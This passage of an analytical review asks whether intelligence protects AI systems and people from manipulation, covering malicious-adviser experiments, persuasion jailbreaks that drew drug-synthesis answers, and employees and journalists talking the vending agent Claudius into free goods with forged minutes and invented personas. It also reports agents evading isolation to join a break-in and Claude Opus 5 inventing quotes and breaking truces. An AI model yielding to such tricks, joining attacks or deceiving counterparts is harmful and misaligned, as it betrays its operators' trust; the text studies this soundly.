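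The harness also needs a threshold for step 4, τ, which Robinson and colleagues set to the agent's measured success rate when working alone. The reasoning, in simplified form, is that if following a helpful adviser nearly always leads to success and following a malicious one nearly always leads to failure, an agent's chance of success from taking advice roughly equals the probability that the adviser is helpful. An agent that succeeds 71% of the time alone should therefore follow an adviser who is 80% likely to be helpful and ignore one who is 20% likely to be. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time alone should ignore both.

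With a malicious adviser, the harness raised the average success rate by 36.4 points, to 66.9%. A simple warning that the adviser might be malicious raised it by 18.1 points. The warning's effect varied widely between models. It raised the success rate by 35 points for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and made no real difference for Grok 4.5.

The harness also made agents reject good advice. With a helpful adviser, it lowered success by 17.2 points, to 73.9%, while the warning lowered it by 15.6 points. The harness took more computation than the warning, and its performance depended heavily on the threshold, τ. With τ at 0.2, agents accepted almost anything, and their success under malicious advice fell to 1.4%, compared with 30.6% with no protection.

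The harness looks less impressive when compared with the models' unaided scores. Agents working without advice succeeded 71.2% of the time. With the harness, they succeeded 66.9% of the time with a malicious adviser and 73.9% with a helpful one, an average of 70.4%. So if half of all advisers were malicious, agents would have done about as well by ignoring all advice. The harness protected them mostly by making them listen less. It clearly helped them tell good advice from bad only in code merging, where they succeeded 63.3% of the time with the malicious adviser and 83.3% with the helpful one, compared with 66.7% alone.

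### How weak the evidence for independence is

Robinson and colleagues also asked whether models that are better at a task are better at resisting bad advice about it. They measured the success of six models on three kinds of task, both alone and with a malicious adviser. Across the 18 pairs of scores, the correlation was 0.28, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.25).

As with the correlations for planted instructions, this result does not show that skill and vigilance are independent. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to +0.66, so a fairly strong link is still possible. The six models' average scores when working alone also differed by only 7 points, and such a narrow range could hide a link.

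The small number of tasks weakens the evidence further. Web navigation had only four, so a single task could change a model's score under malicious advice by 25 points. The correlation is positive only because of one of the 18 pairs of scores, Gemini 3.6 Flash's in web navigation (100% alone and 75% with malicious advice). Without that pair, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.15.

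The first version of the study, from February 2026, gives better evidence because its models differed much more in skill. Five models played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a puzzle impossible to solve. The player had twice as many moves as the best solution needed. The adviser knew the solution and could mislead the player into an unsolvable position or into wasting moves.

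Playing alone, GPT-5 solved every puzzle, Grok 4 Fast solved 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 28%. Robinson and colleagues gave each model a vigilance score from −1 to 1. They counted the games in which the player ignored bad advice or followed good advice, subtracted the games in which it did the opposite, and divided by the number of games in which advice could have made a measurable difference.

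With malicious advisers, GPT-5 scored highest of the five at 0.76, and Grok 4 Fast scored lowest at −0.52. GPT-5 still solved about 88% of the puzzles and Grok 4 Fast only about 24%, although they had done almost equally well alone. A warning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal, but even when warned, Grok 4 Fast did far worse than it had with no adviser.

This contrast is more informative than the correlation. Like KataGo's losses, it shows that great skill at a task does not guarantee resistance to manipulation, though five models are too few to show how often highly skilled systems are vulnerable.

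When models that could solve a puzzle alone were given malicious advice, they used more tokens than they had alone if they still solved it, and generally fewer if they failed. One would expect this pattern if the models had left some of the thinking to the adviser, though the token counts don't prove it.

Robinson and colleagues repeated the game with the six newer models. Malicious advice lowered the average solve rate by 20 points, but Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 did no worse than they had alone. Both had lost more than 40 points on average in the other tasks, so a model's vigilance can depend on the task. Sokoban was also the only setting in which the warning worked better than the harness. The harness relies on the models' ratings of moves, and they rated bad moves less accurately in Sokoban.

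### Judging a speaker's motives

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, looked at one part of vigilance, which is making allowance for what a speaker stands to gain. This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied longer reasoning. They compared models with an idealised listener, who assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend by weighing up

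λ × the listener's gain + (1 − λ) × the speaker's gain.

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). Suppose a product would leave the buyer $10 worse off but earn whoever recommends it $50. For a salesman with λ = 0.2, the total is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 50 = 38, so he recommends it. For a friend with λ = 0.9, the total is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 50 = −4, so she doesn't. A recommendation is therefore good evidence that a product is worth having if it comes from the friend, but weak evidence if it comes from the salesman.

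Strong models of the time behaved much like this listener in short, tidy scenarios about finance, property and medicine. GPT-4o's judgements had a correlation of 0.91 with the ideal, compared with 0.29 to 0.61 for three small models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger and more capable models were more vigilant, which is evidence against independence.

Models built to reason at length did worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini had correlations of about 0.7 with the ideal listener, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 0.33. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received a recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one. The model could evidently take motives into account, but it failed to do so when helping the user.

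The results were much worse with real advertising. Wu, Liu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, hid the product names, and asked three models how good each product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how trustworthy the channel was. The correlations with the ideal listener fell below 0.2. Adding one sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives usually helped, and in one condition raised GPT-4o's correlation from about zero to 0.31. The models did better with short segments than long ones, which suggests that the extra material distracted them.

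A low correlation here doesn't necessarily mean that the models were gullible. The idealised listener considers only motives, and Wu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also have been judging how much a speaker knew. Still, the pattern resembles the one in *Under the Influence*. The models showed an ability in a simple test that they used poorly in a realistic one, and a reminder partly restored their performance. Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. In that case, the claims that need checking may come from the user, whom developers train models to please.

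### Cases where recognition did and did not guide action

Agents do sometimes act on their suspicions. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, a November 2026 study of auditing, an audit partner or a chief financial officer pressed agents to change an estimate. Some messages added an inducement, such as the financial officer's hint about employment. In all 12 settings, agents moved less in the direction the sender wanted after these messages than after messages of the same length and form without an inducement, and the difference was significant in seven. Models with private weights almost always called the employment hint a threat, and in most trials they reported it to someone more senior, as auditing standards require.

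A hint about someone's job is a familiar warning sign, and the auditing profession has a rule for responding to it. A malicious adviser's plausible criticism of code, however, looks just like a good colleague's advice. The audit agents may have done well because they recognised a type of situation with a known response, which is easier than judging an argument on its merits. The test was also imperfect because the inducements praised the agent, and praise might have affected its behaviour separately.

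METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them then joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI says that a "highly capable" internal research model was the main driver, so Higdon's explanation, a lack of intelligence, poorly explains why the agents went along with one another.

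## Chatbots and an AI shopkeeper talked out of their instructions

A jailbroken chatbot that gives an expert answer to a forbidden question has failed to refuse, but it still has the expertise. Most successful jailbreaks are therefore poor evidence that a model lacks ability, and some are evidence of impressive ability, because a model can't be talked into explaining something it doesn't know. Similarly, a chemist who sells drug recipes may be a criminal, but he can still do chemistry. We would call this a failure of motivation in a person. A model's motivation here means only what its training disposes it to do, whether or not it wants anything.

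But a model that refuses a request and then grants it under a transparent pretext may have misunderstood something about people, or about what its rules are for, and that would be an intellectual failing. Suppose a barman refuses to serve a boy of about fifteen, then hands over the beer when the boy says it is for his father, who is parking the car. Even if the barman knows everything about beer, he seems not to have understood the rule, because understanding a rule includes seeing which new facts bear on it and which are only excuses.

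The reply works only if the barman believed the boy. The agents that followed advice they had rated as bad resemble a barman who saw through the boy's story and served him anyway because he hates saying no.

Newer models are harder to persuade than older ones, according to Knowledge at Wharton. But Penn Today reports that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to pull its Fable and Mythos models over fears that people could coax them into revealing security flaws in software.

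### Classic persuasion, tried on language models

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Lennart Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether principles of persuasion would get GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to grant objectionable requests, including one for an insult. The principles came from the well-known seven in *Influence*, a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is a member of Meincke's research team at the Wharton School. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised the share of objectionable requests that the model granted from about 33% to 72%.

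Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then ran a stricter test on three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model how to make six controlled substances. They paired each request that used one of seven principles of persuasion, such as deference to authority, liking for people who praise us or loyalty to our own group, with a control of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in all. Another language model rated each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and two human raters largely agreed with its ratings.

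Compliance rose from 35.3% in the control conversations to 51.3% with persuasion. The rise ranged from 7 to 36 percentage points, depending on the principle. Each principle raised compliance in each model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

These totals don't show how often the models give dangerous help in general, because the researchers deliberately chose substances that the models refused to discuss only some of the time. The ratings also measured how much detail a reply contained, not whether the chemistry would work. But the models answered more than a third of the control requests, so they already had the knowledge, and persuasion changed how often they withheld it.

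In the control conversations, which used no persuasion, compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on how the researchers had worded the neutral request, although the models and substances were the same. That range is wider than the average effect of persuasion. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because context can make an innocent purpose more likely. Still, a model that understood why it should withhold a recipe, and acted on that understanding, would probably respond more consistently. This favours the reply about the barman, and it fits Millière's view that training has given models only shallow habits of refusal.

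Sometimes the models noticed that a user was trying to manipulate them, which today's systems often can't do, according to premise 3 of the argument. One model wrote in its reasoning that "The user is trying to butter me up". People become less susceptible to a tactic once they are aware of it, and Meincke and colleagues expect something similar as models improve, with persuaders becoming subtler in response.

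The effect was much smaller than the 39 points in the first study. However, the newer models differed from GPT-4o mini in size as well as in reasoning, and it was harder to get them to comply with the new requests, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning helped. Meincke and colleagues infer that the weakness lies in patterns absorbed during training, below the level of explicit reasoning. A better test would run the same model with and without reasoning.

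### The shop in Anthropic's office

Running a shop tests ability more directly than refusing a recipe does, because a shopkeeper who can be talked into selling at a loss has failed at the job. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers, kept notes and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service.

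The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. They talked it into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became popular in the office, it quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold them at a loss. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

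Claudius could withstand pressure in some areas. The same model refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but they had not trained Claudius to turn down requests for discounts.

Eagerness to please doesn't explain all of Claudius's mistakes. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Agreeing would have pleased the customer and made a profit of about $85. For a while, Claudius also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. These look like failures of judgement and accuracy, and nobody manipulated Claudius into them.

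Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven such vending machines, which ran on six models in the offices of AI and related companies. None had made a meaningful profit by August 2025, and the company called all its agents "very sycophantic". One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, announced a "Happy Hour" with everything priced at $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

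Andon Labs concluded that the agent lacked general reasoning and intuition as well as the right motivation, because no human would make such a mistake. But when someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, the agent worked out that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. It warned Andon Labs of possible bankruptcy, asked for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. The agent could therefore calculate the loss and understand what it meant, but it hadn't done so before agreeing to the sales. Andon Labs found that reminding agents of their profit goal often got them to pursue it again, much as a reminder about whose instructions to follow protected agents from planted text.

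The agent could do the arithmetic and knew about business, but it lacked the habit of checking itself, which *Cognitive Dark Matter* treats as an ability in its own right. Whether this counts as missing intelligence depends on whether intelligence includes that ability.

### Better tools, stricter procedures and a boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also create payment links to collect money before placing an order. Anthropic didn't add any new defences against tricks.

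By December 2025, the shop had expanded to New York and London and rarely lost money in a week. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an agent named Seymour Cash, to set sales targets and control discounts. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up revenue. When Claudius asked permission to be lenient with a customer, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic suspects the business started making money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model,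 so Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

This suggests that much of the original fault lay in the set-up. If showing an agent what it paid for its stock helps it stop selling below cost, then it probably understood what a loss was but didn't have the purchase price in view. Human shops rely on price lists and checklists too. Anthropic describes such procedures as a kind of institutional memory, and a new employee who did badly without them could reasonably blame their absence.

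However, Claudius could already keep notes in the first phase, and a good manager who kept losing money would have started writing down costs. Anthropic had to introduce that procedure, so the fix shows only that the model could follow it, which is easier than seeing the need for it. Claudius also returned to offering discounts days after giving them up. At least under Chollet's definition, this is stronger evidence against its intelligence than the discounts themselves, because it had the relevant experience and didn't learn from it.

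No one can tell how much of the improvement came from the procedures, because the model, tools and instructions all changed, and Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Some had moved on to other tricks. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, one employee persuaded Claudius, without offering any evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for the same suggestion. Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir was now the actual chief executive, and the project's organisers had to step in.

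### Journalists against the shopkeeper

Anthropic then looked for customers who were not tired of the game, and in November 2025 it let The Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions of the shop for about three weeks. The columnist Joanna Stern stocked the machine and wrote about the trial in an article that To Vima also published.

The first version of Claudius kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it set every price to zero. By the time it had also bought and given away a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, it had lost more than $1,000.

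The second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, refused special requests and price cuts for a while. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet story produced forged company documents, including minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, who accepted the news after some discussion, and everything was free again.

| Trial | Model | Set-up | Result |
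|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic office, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | One agent with web search, email and notes | Lost money |
| Anthropic offices, second phase | Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | Cost records, payment links, compulsory price checks and a CEO agent | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Newsroom, first version | Sonnet 3.7 | As in the first phase | Free goods and a loss of over $1,000 |
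| Newsroom, second version | Sonnet 4.5 | As in the second phase | Held out at first, then gave everything away |

The second version did well with customers who had mostly lost interest in cheating it and badly with determined new ones. This is again the gap between average-case and worst-case performance, but in a job where a determined customer can turn up at any time. A human shop manager might also believe forged minutes, but most would at least phone someone before giving away the stock.

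Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have stopped following its instructions because its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. As the conversation grew, Claudius could more easily lose track of its goals. If so, the failure was partly due to limited memory, which is a limit on ability and has little to do with a tendency to please people. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also told Stern that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use.

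### The successors in 2026

By June 2026 the office machine had become almost dull. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, saying of it, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Petersson's company builds these agents, so his assessment is hardly neutral, but it fits the trend in Anthropic's figures.

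Andon Labs also let about 25 Fortune journalists test a newer agent, Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. The journalists immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a letter forged on hotel notepaper to show that a request had official approval. Rejecting the letter may be only weak evidence of progress since the forged minutes, because the letter seems to have concerned the kind of goods Vendo was already refusing, which even the first Claudius had refused. A closer comparison would have been a forged letter used to request something harmless but financially ruinous, such as free stock.

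Vendo struggled with ordinary work. With dozens of requests arriving at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time. So an agent can resist tricks and still do its job badly, just as a jailbroken chatbot can be good at chemistry but fail to refuse requests it should refuse.

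A more ambitious successor has struggled without anyone tricking it. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs rented a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000 and two human employees. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited in September and found no other customers, an odd mixture of gifts for sale, and $60,000 left. If the rent comes out of that money, five months' rent would account for nearly all of the loss, and a human manager might have done no better. But the reporter's main complaint was that Luna stocks things nobody wants, which is poor commercial judgement and better evidence about ability than a successful trick would be.

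### How far the tendency to please explains the failures

Sycophancy is a model's trained tendency to please the people it deals with. Developers adjust their models using ratings from people, who reward replies that feel polite, helpful and cooperative. Meincke and colleagues think this training also teaches models to give in to social pressure. Models have already learned some of this from human writing, in which people constantly defer to experts and return favours. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness also caused many of Claudius's problems, because Claudius made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

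If this is right, the persuaded chatbots and the generous shopkeeper have a common cause, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The explanation also predicts that changing what developers reward will make a model more or less gullible, even if its general ability doesn't change in the same direction.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model beat its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on nearly all tests of ability but made less money in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs. In the simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a year, bargaining by email with suppliers, some of them fraudulent. Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 at its maximum effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers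 as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent over $9,000 on a "membership".

Anthropic attributes the difference to training. It trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, but left this training out for Opus 4.8 after finding that it contributed to dishonest behaviour. Opus 4.8 was more honest but easier to cheat. Because the two models are closely related, comparing them gives better evidence that resistance to scams depends on specific training than most correlations between different companies' models do.

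Opus 4.8 also often left its machine nearly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. With less reasoning it did considerably better, finishing with $5,787, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7 at the same setting. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled up the model's context, so it had to condense its history more often and forgot more. Sycophancy explains this case less well than it explains Claudius's discounts, because in a version of the simulation with competing shops, Opus 4.8 charged well above its rivals for a Coke and wouldn't lower the price even when sales stopped.

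Someone who doubts that these models are generally intelligent can object that Opus 4.8 must have read a great deal about fraud and shouldn't need special training to be wary of a $9,000 membership. The objection is fair, because knowledge that a system can use only after separate training for each situation is less general than it looks. But the objection is about how well a model transfers what it knows, and would apply equally if no fraudster had ever written to the model.

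The next model showed that gullibility isn't a fixed feature of the Claude family. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished a contest against two rival models with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, broke 11 truces with other agents and paid customers almost nothing in refunds. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate American competition law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements.

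## Highly capable people who are manipulated

A single capable person who is easy to manipulate is enough to refute the strict version of the argument. The probabilistic version is harder to refute, because it depends on how easily people are manipulated compared with AI systems and on whether greater intelligence protects against manipulation.

### Choices steered by a program

The closest human parallel to an attack on an AI system is manipulation designed by a machine. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program, the adversary, solely to steer people's choices. Other researchers later used much the same approach against KataGo.

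The adversary needed far more training than real people could provide. The researchers therefore recorded people doing a task normally, trained a neural network to predict their choices, and froze that network. They trained the adversary against this network, then tested the adversary on new participants recruited online.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face whenever their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would earn one. It tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

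The adversary did this by timing the rewards. It placed the target's rewards on rounds when the person was likely to choose the target, and used up the other square's rewards on rounds when the person was unlikely to choose that square and so wouldn't notice them.

People who came to prefer the target were drawing a sensible conclusion from what they had seen. Legg and Hutter's player, who says yes to a thirteenth banknote, is misled in a similar way. Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, did no better than people, choosing the target 73% of the time when it faced an adversary trained against it. The attacks were also specific to their victims. In simulations, the algorithm chose the target only 55% of the time against the adversary built for people, and the model of human players chose it only 58% of the time against the one built for the algorithm.

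A second task tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials. The adversary could only choose the order of the shapes, with no information about how anyone was responding. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors (3.3% of trials), compared with 9.5 (2.7%) for people who saw the shapes in random order.

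The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and chose how much to invest with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, played against 209 people and made significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. It began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Another adversary, trained to make the outcome fair, narrowed the gap between its earnings and those of the 155 people it played with.

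These experiments show that a program can push generally intelligent beings towards choices it was trained to produce, even without using words. But the stakes were low and the participants had little reason to suspect an opponent, so the results don't show how people would do against an adversary they knew about.

### Pictures altered to mislead people

Researchers can compare people with image classifiers more directly, by showing both the same altered picture. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to mislead ten classifiers at once. They gave each classifier a first stage that blurred the picture roughly as the human eye does. They then showed the photographs to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two answers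 such as "cat" and "dog".

The altered pictures fooled two other classifiers 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with them than with control pictures, which had the same alteration added upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. People with unlimited time to look at the pictures generally weren't fooled.

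In later experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller alterations and set no time limit. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, so participants could choose one without mistaking it for a cat. No colour value differed from the original by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The 389 participants picked the version favoured by the attack 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A neural network that had played no part in designing the pictures picked it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable but tiny.

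Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered pictures more heavily and produced far larger effects. They designed the altered pictures using classifiers trained to resist attack, showed each one for a fifth of a second, and asked people to choose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest alteration they focused on, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Random noise of the same size barely affects people, and showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

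| Study | Effect on people | Effect on programs |
|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues, choice of squares | 70% target choices, against 50% | 73% for Q-learning, with its own adversary |
| Elsayed and colleagues, brief viewing | 4 to 9 more errors per 100 pictures | 57% to 89% of attacks succeeded |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, unlimited viewing | 52% target choices, against 50% | 85.3% target choices |
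| Gaziv and colleagues, larger alterations | About 90% of answers changed | Resistant classifiers needed about half as large an alteration for the same effect |

The studies measured different things, but in all three that used pictures, people were harder to mislead than the classifiers. The gap was smallest for classifiers trained to resist attack, but even those were easier to disrupt than people. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best of these classifiers still lagged behind people on small standard sets of pictures, although training them had taken about as much computation as training GPT-3.5.

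It is also debatable whether Gaziv and colleagues fooled anyone. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a frog to nearly everyone, it may have become a picture of a frog. Elsayed and colleagues dealt with this problem by treating the judgement of people with unlimited time as correct. They warn that researchers trying to fool people with unlimited time would need another way to decide what a picture shows.

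The comparison between people and AI systems also depends on how adversarial examples are defined. Mineault and colleagues write that these examples "are defined by their inscrutability to humans", which makes people immune to them whatever their abilities. Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake, so researchers can test whether people are vulnerable.

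Researchers also disagree about how similarly people and machines see these pictures. Zhou and Firestone, in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), found that people can often work out which label a machine will give to a picture designed to fool it. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that people's agreement with the machine falls to near chance under stricter conditions. In one test, people saw a picture containing a fluorescent orange curve, which the machine had labelled a volcano. They had to choose between a volcano and three other things that might share that feature, such as a table lamp. Even when people agree with the machine, they are predicting its mistake, which is very different from making the mistake themselves.

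Some of the gap between people and classifiers may come from how the classifiers learned. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that most classifiers learned only to label still photographs, whereas people use their eyes for many purposes in a moving, three-dimensional world. Classifiers become more robust when developers train them on more pictures or on several tasks at once. Researchers also cannot inspect and adjust a human visual system as they can a classifier. Elsayed and colleagues accept that people with plenty of time to look may still be highly vulnerable to pictures that nobody knows how to find.

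### Does intelligence protect people from deception?

Studies of fraud, fake emails and false news mostly find that more intelligent people are somewhat harder to deceive. If general intelligence came with resistance to manipulation, as premise 2 suggests, they should be much harder to deceive.

In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) gave 150 psychology students 20 genuine emails and 20 phishing emails, whose senders impersonate someone trustworthy to steal information. The students could keep each email, throw it away or seek more information. They kept 26% of the phishing emails and threw away 22% of the genuine ones.

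Scores on an intelligence test correlated with success on the phishing emails at 0.28, so differences in intelligence accounted for about 8% of the variation in success. A student one standard deviation above average in intelligence would be expected to handle about 79% of the phishing emails correctly instead of 74%, or about one more of the 20 emails. Knowing what phishing is had a slightly stronger correlation with success, at 0.32.

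More intelligent students were also better at recognising genuine emails, with a correlation of 0.24. Suspicion can't explain both results, because it would make students reject genuine emails too. Students who did better on phishing emails generally did worse on genuine ones. Intelligence therefore seems to improve judgement, unlike the vigilance harness, which protected AI agents mainly by making them less receptive.

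The link also appears in other kinds of social judgement. *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity* (Murphy and Hall, 2011) combined 38 samples with 2,988 participants and found a correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and accuracy in reading other people. *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (Rhodes and Wood, 1992), a review of research on persuasion, also found that less intelligent people were easier to influence, although persuasion doesn't always require deception.

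In that review, people with moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem. One explanation is that people have to take in a message before they can yield to it, and self-esteem affects the two steps differently. Similarly, GPT-2 resisted some planted instructions because it was bad at following instructions in general.

Several studies of older adults find that mental ability helps against fraud. In Zhang, Charness and Boot (2023), *The Relevance of Cognitive Abilities in Fraud Detection*, reasoning, memory and speed together explained 14% of the differences in how well 230 people told fraudulent scenarios from honest ones. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (2017) found that overall mental ability helped to predict which of 121 older people had been victims of fraud, even after allowing for honesty and conscientiousness.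 These results may partly reflect decline in old age, so they don't show that a brilliant adult is much safer than an average one.

Education seems to protect people less than thinking skills do. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined 31 American studies in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true. People who did well on problems with tempting wrong answers were clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones. More educated people were not reliably better at it, and were slightly more inclined to call any headline true. In *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* (2021), less educated people were more susceptible, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for mental ability.

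The evidence on whether experience makes people less susceptible to phishing is mixed. *A review of organization-oriented phishing research* (2024) describes a study at a university in the Emirates in which senior students fell for phishing more often than junior ones. In other studies, the more susceptible group was sometimes older and sometimes younger.

Intelligence may not help people notice their own weaknesses. The "bias blind spot" is the tendency to see biases in other people's thinking more readily than in one's own. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that people with greater cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. In the same study, people without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. Later research has not consistently found a larger blind spot in people with greater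 cognitive ability.

Popular accounts sometimes turn this into the claim that clever people are more biased. A LessWrong comment, *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, corrects one such account by pointing out that, according to West and colleagues, most other biases are less common among people with greater cognitive ability. The finding is also about self-knowledge, so it doesn't show that clever people are easier to deceive.

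The human correlations look very similar to those for AI agents, whose resistance to planted instructions and malicious advice correlated with ability at about 0.3. The studies measured different things in different populations, so the match may be a coincidence. But nobody concludes from a correlation of 0.28 that a student who keeps a phishing email lacks general intelligence. The correlation for AI agents is also too weak to justify that conclusion about a model, so anyone who draws it needs evidence from how the model was fooled.

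### Newton, Greenspan and the difference between deception and bad judgement

Exceptional ability is not enough to protect a person from manipulation. In 1720 Isaac Newton sold his shares in Britain's South Sea Company at a large profit, bought more at much higher prices, and lost heavily when the market collapsed. Historians have questioned the story, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko concludes in *Newton's financial misadventures in the South Sea Bubble* (2019) that it is almost certainly correct.

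Stephen Greenspan, an American psychologist, wrote a book called *Annals of Gullibility*. In December 2008, around the time it came out, he learned that he had lost a good part of his retirement savings to Bernard Madoff, who had been inventing investment returns for years. Greenspan later blamed his ignorance of finance, his unwillingness to do anything about it, and his trust in people who seemed to know more.

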